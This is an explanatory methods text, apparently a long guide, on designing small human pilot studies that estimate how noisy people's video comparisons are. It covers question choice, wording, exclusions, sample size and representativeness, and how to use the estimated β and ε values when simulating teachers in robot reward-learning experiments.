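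Pilot sessions in which people push or pull a robot also need to account for differences in strength. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is a pilot study of how people judge the chance that a robot will disturb their reach. Each participant first pushed sideways as hard as they could for three seconds, and the team set the robot's push to 80% of that force. Otherwise, weaker participants would have faced a harder task, and the results would have reflected strength as well as judgment.

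### Choosing the questions

Comparisons differ in how much they reveal about β. When two videos are almost equally good, people guess, whatever their β. When one is far better, nearly everyone picks it. The contribution of one answer to the estimate (its Fisher information) is

reward gap² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a right answer. This is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4, where people err about 8% of the time. The table shows each gap's contribution as a share of that maximum, for three people with different values of β.

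| Reward gap | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Under 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 93% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 20% |
| 3 | 38% | 93% | 2% |
| 5 | 76% | 38% | Under 1% |

Researchers need a range of gaps because they don't know β before the pilot, and because the range lets them separate β from ε. Each gap should include several different pairs, since a single pair may not be typical of its gap. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated a fixed set of clips and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

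Some pairs should appear twice, with left and right swapped the second time. The repeats measure consistency and expose anyone who keeps pressing the same button, because they will contradict themselves on every repeated pair. Studies that only compare two methods can do without repeats. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) had ten people compare videos of a robot that copied movements from human video demonstrations with videos of a robot that a person steered remotely. No pair appeared in more than one round, so the answers can't be used to measure how reliably each person judges.

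The same study also shows why an "equal" button matters. Its reported win rates imply that about 13% of comparisons ended in a tie, even though participants could express a preference on a slider from −100 to 100. If the simulated teacher will declare ties or skip questions, participants need buttons for both, and researchers have to keep those answers. Reward-learning studies usually discard "can't tell" answers, which is reasonable when training a reward, but researchers running a pilot need them to choose the skip setting.

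A few pairs should have an answer that nobody could miss while paying attention. They help identify people who click without watching.

Finally, the videos should come from both early and late in training, since late behaviors tend to look alike and may be harder to judge. One way to get them is to train the robot once with an oracle and save videos along the way. *BlenDAgger* (2026) used a similar approach in a study where participants corrected both a robot's original behavior and a version improved by one round of further training. The team had prepared the improved version from expert data, so all participants corrected the same one. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) planned all the robot's motions in advance, including some that were slightly off target or headed for the wrong color. The 120 participants could correct the robot, but it didn't learn from their corrections.

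Where possible, the pilot should include videos from both early and late in training at each reward gap. If all the late pairs are close and all the early pairs are obvious, researchers can't tell whether errors come from the stage of training or the size of the gap.

### Instructions that don't change the answer

The wording of a question can change what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle usually loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. A person can judge a clip of the vehicle by the points collected in it, or by how close each move was to the best one available. These criteria can favor different clips when one shows a detour for coins and the other shows the vehicle heading for its destination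 but ends before it arrives.

A researcher who counts only the points in the clip would think someone who prefers the second vehicle is mistaken. In an experiment with nine people per version of the question, wording designed to focus attention on those points moved answers significantly in that direction. Wording that emphasized good decisions had a similar effect, but it wasn't statistically significant.

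The pilot should therefore use exactly the wording planned for the final test. For the drink robot, researchers can also avoid the conflict by choosing videos that both show a complete movement from the same starting point. If the robot's movements have predictable results, the two ways of judging then give the same answer.

The screen shouldn't show the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants each clip's total points without telling them to use the number, and their answers moved significantly toward those totals. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed this total to five volunteers as a tiebreaker and asked them to avoid "equal" answers. That may produce more useful training labels, but in a pilot it would hide errors and ties.

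People still have to understand the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught it through practice maps that introduced one or two ideas at a time and let participants drive the vehicle themselves. Afterward, a survey tested whether participants had understood the task and paid attention. A short quiz before the questions would also help, because researchers could still correct misunderstandings. *CRED* (2026) defined the true reward for the robot's task in its instructions, but a few participants' answers led to much worse reward estimates than the others'. The paper suggests that these participants may not have followed the instructions, which a quiz could have checked.

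Practice should teach participants how to use the buttons and what the assigned reward is, but not a method for calculating the answer. Training people to calculate makes their answers fit the formula better, so the noise measured in the pilot would apply to the final participants only if they got the same training. The training can also tire people. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a method in one grid world and then tested them in another, those who had learned the harder method said it was harder to concentrate.

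A dry run with a few people can reveal such problems cheaply. In *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (2024), five people tried an experiment with 11 animated characters and said they got bored and tired, so the team cut the number of characters to six. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people each received $25 to answer a survey and criticize every question. Four of them made most of the roughly 73 comments. Answers from a dry run shouldn't count toward the estimate of β if the researchers change the questions afterward.

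### Order, exclusions and pay

Question order matters because people tire and gain experience during a session. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one item can also affect how people see the next. A mediocre video may look good after a terrible one. Shuffling the questions separately for each participant keeps these effects from being concentrated in one kind of pair. It also lets researchers check for fatigue by comparing errors early and late in the session.

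Researchers should write down the exclusion rules before they see any answers, because each person they remove can change β. Common rules can also remove data that a pilot needs. *InterPReT* (2026) tested a way for untrained people to teach a driving program. Of 39 recruits, four didn't finish, and the team removed one more whose performance was over three standard deviations from the average. In a noise pilot, that rule could remove someone who followed the instructions but made unusually many errors, which are part of what the researchers want to measure.

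Attention checks can cause a milder version of the same problem. If researchers exclude people for wrong answers on obvious pairs, the remaining participants will have a lower ε. The exclusion rule should therefore remove people who click at random but keep those who occasionally slip. With eight obvious pairs and a limit of two mistakes, someone who clicks at random would pass 14% of the time, and someone with a 5% slip rate would fail less than 1% of the time.

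When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded a participant in their later experiments, they recruited a replacement who answered the same pairs. This keeps the planned mix of questions complete.

The consent form should describe the task, its length, any recordings and the right to stop. A flat fee is the simplest payment. Kaufmann and colleagues report that several studies found no improvement in label quality from performance bonuses, and that higher pay sometimes led people to do more work but not better work. If the final test will offer a bonus, though, the pilot should offer it too. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, every participant received the full bonus because the team had set the robot's performance in advance. If participants believe that a robot is learning from them when it isn't, the researchers should tell them the truth afterward.

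Pilot participants shouldn't return for the final test. They have already practiced and may remember the videos, so they would probably make fewer errors than a newcomer. The researchers have also fitted the simulator to these people's answers, so accurate predictions for the same people would be weak evidence that it works for anyone else.

### An hour with the drink robot

Suppose the large experiment will use simulated customers to compare algorithms that learn from choices between two videos. The customers' parameters are β, ε, a tie threshold and a skip threshold. The screen has four buttons: left, right, equal and can't tell.

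Each participant answers for two invented customers. The first, from the earlier examples, gives 3 points for juice, takes away 2 for a path over the pan and adds 0.2 for a quicker arm. The second customer's card swaps the values for juice and speed. The same two videos, differing only in speed, therefore have a reward gap of 0.2 for the first customer and 3 for the second. If participants make many mistakes on speed even when it is worth 3 points, their errors depend on what they can see as well as on the reward gap.

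The plan has 100 questions, half for each customer.

| Questions | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.2: only the least important wish differs | 10 | Tie threshold |
| Gap of 1: the better video meets the customer's main wish but goes over the pan | 16 | β |
| Gap of 2: only the path differs | 16 | β |
| Gap of 3: only the most important wish differs | 16 | β, and the effect of appearance |
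| Gap of 5: one video is better on both path and main wish | 12 | ε |
| Second showing of eight pairs with a gap of 1 and eight with a gap of 2, sides swapped | 16 | Consistency |
| Both videos are bad | 6 | Skip threshold |
| The robot hits the pan in one video only | 8 | Attention |

If each question takes 12 seconds, half of it to watch the videos and half to decide, 100 questions take 20 minutes. That is an assumption to check in the dry run. The full session would look like this:

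| Part | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Consent form and background questions | 5 |
| Instructions, first card, practice and quiz | 10 |
| 50 questions for the first customer | 10 |
| Break, second card and quiz | 5 |
| 50 questions for the second customer | 10 |
| Ten pairs shown twice, answered by the participant's own taste | 4 |
| Interview | 8 |
| Explanation of the study and payment | 3 |
| Total | 55 |

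Half the participants start with the second card, so that practice and tiredness affect both customers equally. At the hourly rates that Huang et al. and Candon et al. paid, each participant would receive about $18 to $21.

The repeated pairs can reveal a systematic error even in one person. A participant with β = 1 and purely random errors should contradict themselves on about five of the 16 pairs, and has only about a 0.3% chance of never doing so.

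The estimates of β and ε are less precise. If the participant's true values are β = 1 and ε = 0.05, a one-hour session leaves a standard error of about 0.4 for β and 0.07 for ε. If researchers knew that the participant never slipped, the standard error of β would be about 0.2. One session therefore gives a rough estimate of β for each person, but researchers have to estimate ε from the whole group because its standard error for one person is larger than ε itself.

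### Software for the session

RLHF-Blender, a program Metz and colleagues introduced in 2023, can handle much of this. It has three parts: a screen where people watch episodes and give feedback, a processor that selects the episodes and converts the answers into a standard format, and a connection to software that trains reward models. Researchers can turn individual feedback types on or off. To collect comparisons, they would leave only the ranking tool on and limit it to two videos.

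The program can work with a robot that learns during the session, but Metz and colleagues prefer recorded episodes because a live robot may need careful synchronization. They suggest collecting episodes from agents of different skill levels. This suits a pilot that needs both early and late behavior.

It can pick the next episodes at random or choose those that are hardest to predict for a reward model trained in the background. A "progressive" mode shows better and better behavior to imitate the course of training. This makes the session more realistic, but behavior from late in training always appears when people are most tired, so random order is safer for estimating noise. Researchers can also switch between modes or collections partway through, for example between the two customers' questions.

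The program stores each answer with a time stamp, an anonymous participant number and a reference to the episodes. Researchers can use the true reward of those episodes to calculate the reward gap for each answer. The drink-robot plan would still need custom work, such as selecting pairs by reward gap and swapping the sides of repeated pairs. The software was still in development when the paper appeared, so a dry run should test the program as well as the questions.

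## How well a few participants represent other people

An hour-long pilot session gives researchers a rough β for each participant. The simulated customers, however, stand for people who never took part. Three separate questions decide how well the participants represent them:

- How precisely does the pilot measure each person? More answers per person improve this.
- How much do people differ from one another? Only more people can show this.
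- Do the people who signed up resemble the people who will later teach the robot? More participants of the same kind don't help here.

### More answers or more people

Suppose the average customer has β = 1.39, which means 20% errors at a reward gap of 1, and that β varies between customers with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of customers would then have a β from 0.59 to 2.19, which corresponds to error rates from 36% down to 10%. The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption.

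The standard error of the group's average β is

√[(s² + e²) / N]

where N is the number of participants, s is the between-person standard deviation and e is the standard error of one person's β. At a gap of 1, e is about 0.56 after 20 answers and 0.18 after 200. To get a 95% interval, researchers multiply the result by a number from the t distribution, which is 4.30 for 3 people and 2.09 for 20.

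| People | Answers each | Total answers | 95% interval for the average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | ±2.42 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | ±2.04 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±1.99 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±0.46 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | ±0.36 |

Collecting more answers from the same people helps little because it reduces only e and leaves s, the differences between people, unchanged. With unlimited answers from three people, researchers would know exactly how reliable those three are but would still know little about anyone else.

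For three people with 20 answers each, the interval for the average β runs from −1.0 to 3.8. The upper end corresponds to a 2% error rate, and a value below zero would describe someone who prefers the worse video. Estimating the logarithm of β would rule out these impossible negative values, but with three people the average would still be very uncertain. For 20 people, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.85, which corresponds to error rates from 28% to 14%.

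With three people, more than half of the interval's width comes from having to estimate the standard deviation from the same three people. If researchers already knew that the standard deviation was 0.8, the interval would be ±1.1 instead of ±2.4.

Each new participant also costs time before answering anything. In the drink-robot session, the consent form, instructions, break, interview and payment take 31 minutes, while a question takes 0.2 minutes. For a fixed total of participant time, the most precise average comes from asking each person

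√[(31 / 0.2) × (6.25 / 0.64)] ≈ 39 questions

where 6.25 is the variance that a single answer at a gap of 1 would leave in β, and 0.64 is s². Going well beyond that number isn't very costly. With 100 questions, the same precision takes about 15% more time, which may be worth it if the extra questions measure slips and ties.

### The spread is harder to estimate than the average

A simulator meant to include both reliable and unreliable customers also needs a value for s, and three people are too few to estimate it well. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one, so an observed 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.4 to 5. With 20 people, the range narrows to 0.76–1.46 times the observed value.

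The spread of the estimates also includes measurement error. If people's true β has a standard deviation of 0.8, their estimates after 20 answers each will have a standard deviation of about √(0.8² + 0.56²) = 0.98, where 0.56 is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Researchers can subtract the error variance, but in a small pilot the result may be zero or negative, and they would conclude that everyone has the same β. At 20 answers each, this would happen about 28% of the time with three people and well under 1% of the time with 20 people.

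Fitting one β to everyone's answers causes another problem. Suppose half the participants have β = 0.5, half have β = 3, and nobody clicks the wrong button by accident.

| Reward gap | Actual error rate of the group | Error rate predicted by one β of 1.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.1% |

The single β fits the errors at a gap of 1 but badly underestimates those on obvious pairs. Researchers would probably add a flat error rate ε of about 4% to correct this. Every simulated customer would then occasionally err on obvious pairs, whereas half of the real customers almost never do and the other half err 8% of the time.

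Real participants seem to differ this much in how predictable they are. In the first drink-robot study by Wilde and colleagues, the learned reward predicted some people's held-out slider answers much better than others'. The reported standard error of 1.2 over 18 people implies that the log probability of a person's ten answers had a standard deviation of about 5 across people. If one bell curve described everybody's errors and the robot knew everybody's reward, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.2. Some of the extra variation may come from the robot learning some people's rewards better than others', but a single σ for all customers still looks doubtful.

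### Kinds of people the pilot never meets

Some participants differ in ways that no value of β can express. For example, one person in the robot-arm study by Huang and colleagues grew stricter over time. If one customer in five behaves like this, a pilot with three people has a 51% chance (0.8³ = 0.512) of including none of them. The researchers would then have no reason to give the simulated teacher a standard that changes over time.

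A pilot needs 14 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and 59 if the group makes up a twentieth. Even if the pilot includes such a person, it doesn't show how common that type is. If one of three participants is of that type, the result is statistically compatible with a true share of anywhere from 1% to 91%. If none of 20 participants behaves in some way, up to 14% of customers still might.

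### The case for studying a few people closely

A study with three participants would be normal in some parts of psychology. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend small-N designs, in which a few people each answer many questions. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how quickly memories fade by testing only himself, and his result has held up for over a century. Vision researchers often publish results from two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign that their field has suffered from the failed replications seen in social psychology.

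In these designs, each participant counts as a repetition of the whole experiment, so if six people out of six show the same pattern, the experiment has succeeded six times. Averaging over a large group can hide which people show the pattern. Smith and Little simulated four people whose response times did or did not show an interaction between two factors, with 400 trials in each of four conditions. Analyzing each person separately detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in those who had it. Analyzing the group average nearly always detected it when all four people had it, but only about 30% of the time when some did not.

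If a pilot is meant to find the right formula for the noise, there is a good argument for having a few people answer many questions each. Researchers may want to know whether errors become rarer as the reward gap grows, or whether they depend more on how similar two videos look. Three people with several hundred answers each could show this clearly. If only half of all people followed a pattern, all three participants would show it just one time in eight.

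Smith and Little themselves recommend more participants when the goal is to estimate population parameters, when observing people changes what they do, or when each person can provide only limited data. All three conditions apply to estimating the average β. The average and spread of β are population parameters, people who teach a robot get better with practice, and few volunteers will compare videos for ten hours.

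Small-N studies also succeed partly because researchers deliberately reduce the differences between people. Vision researchers use practiced observers, who vary less from one another and from one trial to the next, and adjust the difficulty until everyone performs equally well. In a pilot for a robot whose customers are beginners, practiced lab members would make the noise and the spread between people look too small. Adjusting the difficulty could be useful, though. Researchers could change the reward gap for each participant until that person errs 20% of the time. β is then 1.39 divided by that gap, so the pilot still measures how much people differ.

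*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that studies with too few participants usually miss real effects, and that when they do find one, it is often because the small sample happens to exaggerate it. This criticism concerns effects averaged over people, which small-N researchers mostly aren't trying to measure. According to *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, they treat the individual as the unit to replicate and don't seek to estimate population parameters. A noise pilot has both aims, so it might use long sessions with three people to choose the formula and short sessions with 20 or more to estimate its values.

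### Estimating each person and the group together

With short sessions, individual estimates are unstable. Smith and Little report work on models of memory and categorization in which data averaged over the group often gave better parameter estimates than individual data when each person had completed only a few trials. Partial pooling, also known as hierarchical modeling, avoids having to choose between the two. It estimates everyone's β together with the group's average and spread, on the assumption that each person's β comes from a common distribution, such as a bell curve. The result for each person is roughly

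w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

With the assumed spread of 0.8, w is 0.67 after 20 answers and 0.95 after 200, so the group affects a person's estimate less as that person answers more questions. The table shows the most probable β for three people who each answered 20 questions at a gap of 1. These values are calculated from the exact probabilities of their answers, with the group's average of 1.39 and spread of 0.8 treated as known.

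| Right answers out of 20 | Person's own estimate of β | With partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20 | Infinite | 2.4 |

The participant who made no errors now gets a finite β without researchers adding imaginary wrong answers to their data, because the other participants' answers provide the prior that researchers would otherwise have to invent.

Partial pooling makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but the pooled estimates vary less than people actually do. In this example, the standard deviation would be about 0.66 for the pooled estimates, 0.98 for the separate estimates, and 0.8 for the true values. A simulator should therefore use the model's estimate of s, not the spread of the pooled estimates.

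The method can also fail if the assumed distribution is wrong, as Smith and Little point out. If half of all people have β = 0.5 and half have β = 3, a bell curve pulls everyone's estimate toward 1.75, a value that nobody has. Researchers can fit a two-group version and check whether it predicts held-out answers better. But three participants provide barely enough data to estimate one spread, let alone two groups, and the result depends mostly on the distribution the researchers assumed for s.

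### What the rules for pilot size were made for

Clinical researchers have several rules for the size of a pilot. In *Sample size of 12 per group rule of thumb*, Julious (2005) recommends 12 participants per group for pilot clinical trials when there is no earlier information. He bases this on feasibility, the precision of the mean and variance, and regulatory considerations.

These rules are mostly meant to help researchers estimate an outcome's standard deviation from a pilot so they can calculate the size of the main trial. A trial that compares two treatments needs more patients if the outcome varies more from patient to patient. Browne's *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995) shows that using the standard deviation from a small pilot will quite likely leave the main study with too few participants. He recommends planning with an upper confidence limit on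 the standard deviation instead.

Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, compare common rules for choosing the size of a pilot. Browne cites a general rule of at least 30 people, and Teare and colleagues recommend 70 to estimate the standard deviation more precisely. Kieser and Wassmer arrived at 20 to 40 by minimizing the combined size of the pilot and a main trial of 80 to 250 patients. Sim and Lewis did a similar calculation with a stricter confidence limit and got at least 55. Whitehead and colleagues themselves recommend 10 people per group if the main trial should be able to detect a large treatment effect, and up to 75 per group if it should be able to detect a very small one.

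The next table applies some of these numbers to a noise pilot, which has only one group. It uses the same assumptions as before, with 20 answers per person.

| People | Average β | True spread, as a multiple of the observed one | Chance of missing a one-in-five type | Chance of missing a one-in-twenty type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.42 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 51% | 86% |
| 12 | ±0.62 | 0.71 to 1.70 | 7% | 54% |
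| 30 | ±0.36 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 70 | ±0.23 | 0.86 to 1.20 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

Twelve participants are much better than three, but they would still miss a type of person who makes up one in twenty of the population more often than not. Thirty participants give a usable average and a fair idea of how much people vary.

The clinical calculations also balance the size of the pilot against the size of the main trial. Each extra pilot patient makes the estimate of the standard deviation more precise and so allows a smaller main trial, until the pilot adds more patients than it saves. The main experiment in reward learning uses simulated customers, who cost almost nothing, so a larger noise pilot doesn't save any participants there. The pilot's size should instead depend on how much the experiment's conclusion changes with β. Twelve people may be enough if one algorithm wins at every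 plausible β.

Browne's upper limit is easier to apply here. To get an 80% upper limit on the spread, researchers would multiply the observed standard deviation by 2.1 for three people, by 1.25 for 12 and by 1.14 for 30. Overestimating the standard deviation is cautious in a clinical trial, because it only leads to extra patients. But a larger spread isn't necessarily a harder test in a simulation, because it adds very reliable customers as well as very unreliable ones.

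Other guidance recommends more caution about pilots. In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer and colleagues expect that researchers who use a pilot to decide whether to run a study and how large to make it will abandon worthwhile studies and make the ones they do run too small. Kraemer and colleagues don't object to pilots for other purposes, so their warning applies to a noise pilot only if researchers also use it to plan the final test with people. In *Pilot Studies*, NCCIH, a US government health research center, advises choosing a pilot's size on practical grounds, since a pilot isn't meant to test hypotheses. This makes sense for checking whether a procedure works, but a noise pilot has to produce estimates, and their precision depends on its size.

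In *Guidance for using pilot studies to inform the design of intervention trials*, Bell, Whitehead and Julious (2018) accept that estimates from small pilots are poor and recommend repeating the main trial's calculations under different assumptions. This advice suits simulation particularly well because simulated experiments are easy to repeat.

### Who actually took part

All of these intervals assume that participants are a random sample of the people of interest, which is rarely close to true in reward-learning pilots. Wilde and colleagues set the noise using three men aged 27 to 40. The participants in their two later studies were aged 20 to 56, and each study included five women. Huang and colleagues recruited 16 women and 8 men from a university campus. Fourteen of the 24 were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none was older than 34.

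A larger sample doesn't correct a mismatch between the participants and the people they represent. If students have an average β of 1.39, older customers have an average of 0.9, and a café serves equal numbers of both, the average for its customers is about 1.15. A pilot with 2,000 students would give an interval from 1.35 to 1.43, which is narrow but doesn't include the café's average.

Psychologists have the same problem, and recruiting more people from the same group doesn't solve it. *Small is beautiful* cites Henrich and colleagues on samples "inherently biased toward certain demographic groups". *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* adds that studies with large groups depend heavily on undergraduates who happen to be available, and often don't define the population they are supposed to represent.

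People may differ even in a task as basic as judging two videos. Smith and Little describe a study by Helen Ross in which people from rural areas were more susceptible than city dwellers to certain visual illusions about the length of lines. Smith and Little know of no direct replication, though others have found similar results. If the surroundings people grow up in affect how long a line looks, they might also affect how well people judge a robot's distance from a pan.

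### Age, culture and expertise

The best recent evidence on how groups differ comes from people comparing language models' answers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

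In the same study, participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 or over did so in 12.5%. If the same is true of robot videos, a tie threshold fitted to students would be about 22% too low for older customers, assuming small reward gaps are evenly spread. An ordinary pilot would be too small to detect this difference, which takes roughly 2,000 comparisons from each age group even if every answer is independent.

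Very large datasets can also have little data for some groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports vote counts by ethnic group for data from the same project. The largest group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392, so any error rate for the smallest group would be about three times less precise than one for the largest.

People differ within countries as well as between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. The sample from each country was representative in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies to each. The replies were written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular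 ones. In all five countries, people differed widely in the values they preferred. Researchers would therefore learn very little about any of these countries from a pilot with one person from each.

Some of the spread that Zhang and colleagues found must be measurement error, since each person's score on a dimension averages only about seven choices. If someone picked at random among the three written replies, their score would vary by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models tend to produce replies with similar values, so people who want something else can't show it by choosing among them. Similarly, a pilot can reveal that older customers misjudge speed only if some of its videos differ in speed.

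Evidence on expertise is much weaker. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) says that preferences vary with expertise, for example that a software engineer debugging production code wants different explanations than a student new to programming. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, and it concerns what people want, not their β. Whether robot experts have a higher β than beginners remains open. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method for language models, lists as open questions how volunteers compare with other raters and whether repeated labeling changes people's preferences. If it does, experienced paid raters would be a poor substitute for customers.

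How noisy people's answers are may also be correlated with what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human ratings leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. The effect is probably weaker for drinks, because these ratings concerned values, on which many people may have no settled opinion. But if the least reliable customers also tend to have different preferences from the rest, a simulator that assigns β and the reward weights independently will leave out that correlation.

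For the drink robot, researchers should write down who the customers will be and recruit participants to match. If a third of the customers will be over 55, a third of the participants should be too. When that isn't possible, researchers can calculate β separately for each age group and weight the results by each group's share of the customers. This works only if the pilot includes enough participants from every group.

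### A new task or a new screen

Even a pilot with a large, representative sample measures noise on only one task with one interface. The calculations by Whitehead and colleagues assume that nothing changes between the pilot and the main trial, and a noise pilot needs the same assumption. If β varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages for two tasks will typically differ by about 0.7, however many people take part in the pilot. A pilot with one task also provides only one observation for judging how well its estimate transfers to other tasks.

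There are good reasons to expect such differences. Huang and colleagues say that strictness may depend on the task, because their participants could easily see how far the cup was from the ball. They also doubt that their results apply to other kinds of feedback, such as spoken comments, and suggest that teaching styles could differ between a school and a factory or between the United States and Japan. In both main studies by Wilde and colleagues, people rated the three-way choice easier to use than the slider (4.5 to 3.8 and 4.6 to 3.6 on a five-point scale). The robot and videos were the same for both interfaces, so the difference came from the interface.

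Small details of the procedure may also matter. Before participants taught the drink robot, Wilde and colleagues had each of them fill in a form about what they wanted, to encourage consistent answers. A café customer fills in no such form and might be less consistent than the pilot suggests. Noise can also change over time, even if the screen stays the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drifting labels among the common problems with preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

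Researchers can test transfer directly by having the same people use both the old and the new interface. This takes fewer participants than comparing two separate groups, because each person's general reliability cancels out. If each β estimated from a session has a standard error of 0.4, and the change of interface affects everyone equally, a test with ten people who use both would measure the change to within ±0.40, compared with ±0.84 for two separate groups of ten. As with the two customer cards, half the participants should start with the old interface and half with the new one.

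## Using the estimates in the large simulated experiment

After a pilot with 20 people, researchers might know that the average customer's β lies between 0.93 and 1.85, most likely near 1.39, and that customers differ from one another. They can put this into the simulator in three ways:

- Insert the average. Every simulated customer has β = 1.39.
- Vary the customers. Each run gets a new simulated customer, whose β comes from the distribution fitted to the participants.
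- Cover the range. The researchers repeat the whole experiment with several averages between 0.93 and 1.85.

### When the average misleads

Inserting people's average accuracy takes the least work, and it gives the right result if an algorithm's score rises linearly with accuracy, but often it doesn't. Suppose a robot asks the same question five times and goes with the majority answer. If every customer is right 80% of the time and the answers are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

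Now suppose that half the customers are right 98% of the time and the other half 62%. The average accuracy is still 80%, but the majority of five is right almost 100% of the time for the accurate customers and only 72% of the time for the others, an average of 86%. Repetition can't help the accurate customers much because they make hardly any errors, and it still leaves the inaccurate ones wrong 28% of the time.

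The 86% applies only if one customer gives all five answers. If the software picks a new customer for each answer, every answer has an 80% chance of being right, regardless of whether the others were right, and the result is 94% again. A simulator for a robot with one teacher therefore has to pick one customer at the start of a run and keep that customer until the end.

Averaging customers' β values also gives a different result from averaging their accuracies. At a reward gap of 1, a customer who is right 98% of the time has β = 3.9, and one who is right 62% of the time has β = 0.49. Their mean accuracy is 80%, but a customer with their mean β of 2.2 is right 90% of the time.

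Varying the settings between simulated customers avoids both problems, but the distribution needs some care. A bell curve with a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.8 would give about 4% of customers an impossible negative β, so the simulator should draw the logarithm of β from a bell curve instead. If the participants who slipped most also called the most ties, the simulator should draw both settings together, because separate draws would lose that correlation.

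A careful experiment simulates a whole population of varied customers for each plausible average and spread. Varying the customers doesn't replace covering this range, because it represents real differences between people, which would remain even with a million participants in the pilot. The range exists because the pilot was small, and simulating more customers does not narrow it.

Some published simulations cover a range of noise levels without measuring that range in people. Candon and colleagues simulated people with β = 0.1, 1 and 10 before their pizza study, and also tested learners that assumed the wrong β. At a reward gap of 1, the simulated people would choose nearly at random with β = 0.1 and nearly perfectly with β = 10. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) used three simulated advisers. The "realistic"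 adviser's accuracy and frequency of advice came from a trial with people, while the "pessimistic" one never gave advice. Extremes like these are reasonable when nobody has measured people, but few algorithms will do best at both ends, and a pilot helps by ruling out most of the range.

### Why extra noise is not the safe choice

A low guess at β is usually cautious for the learner, but not for the simulator. The simulator's noise determines the problem the algorithms have to solve. If its customers make more errors than the pilot suggests, the experiment can favor algorithms that guard against errors people don't make.

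The drink robot could use either of two simple algorithms. The customer has 15 yes-or-no wishes, such as ice or no ice, and will answer 15 questions. The ask-once algorithm asks about every wish once. The ask-three-times algorithm asks about five wishes three times each, uses the majority answer for each, and doesn't ask about the other ten. The robot gains 2 points for each wish it learns correctly and loses 5 for each it gets wrong, because the customer gets something they didn't want. It scores 0 for each wish it never asked about.

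If p is the chance of a right answer, the expected scores are

ask once: 15 × [2p − 5(1 − p)]

ask three times: 5 × [2m − 5(1 − m)], where m = 3p² − 2p³

and m is the chance that the majority of three answers is right. With a reward gap of 1 in every question and the same β for every customer, the scores are:

| Simulator's β | Right answers | Ask once | Ask three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | −9.6 | −1.2 |
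| 0.93 | 72% | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 1.16 | 76% | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 1.85 | 86% | 15.7 | 8.2 |

If real customers have β = 1.39, ask-once is better by 2.7 points. An experimenter who simulated them with more noise to be cautious, at β = 0.5, would find ask-three-times better by a wide margin and choose it. Too little noise can cause the opposite mistake, as when an oracle made MRN look better than PEBBLE. Because an error in either direction can lead to the wrong choice, the experimenter needs to use the best available estimate of β and also test values above and below it.

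The mixed population also changes this comparison. With half the customers right 98% of the time and half 62%, ask-once still scores 9.0 on average, because its score rises linearly with accuracy, while ask-three-times drops from 6.4 to 4.3. But for the less accurate half, ask-once scores −9.9 and ask-three-times −1.3. Ask-once is therefore better on average but much worse for half the customers, which a single mean score would not show.

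### Checking the simulator against the pilot

Before the large run, researchers can check the simulator by repeating the pilot 1,000 times with simulated customers, using the same questions in the same order, and seeing whether the real participants' results would be unusual among the simulated ones. To keep the test fair, they fit the settings to four-fifths of the participants, predict the results of the rest, and rotate until everyone has been left out once. Leaving out whole people is a harder test than leaving out some of each person's answers, and it is closer to the simulator's purpose of imitating people who weren't in the pilot.

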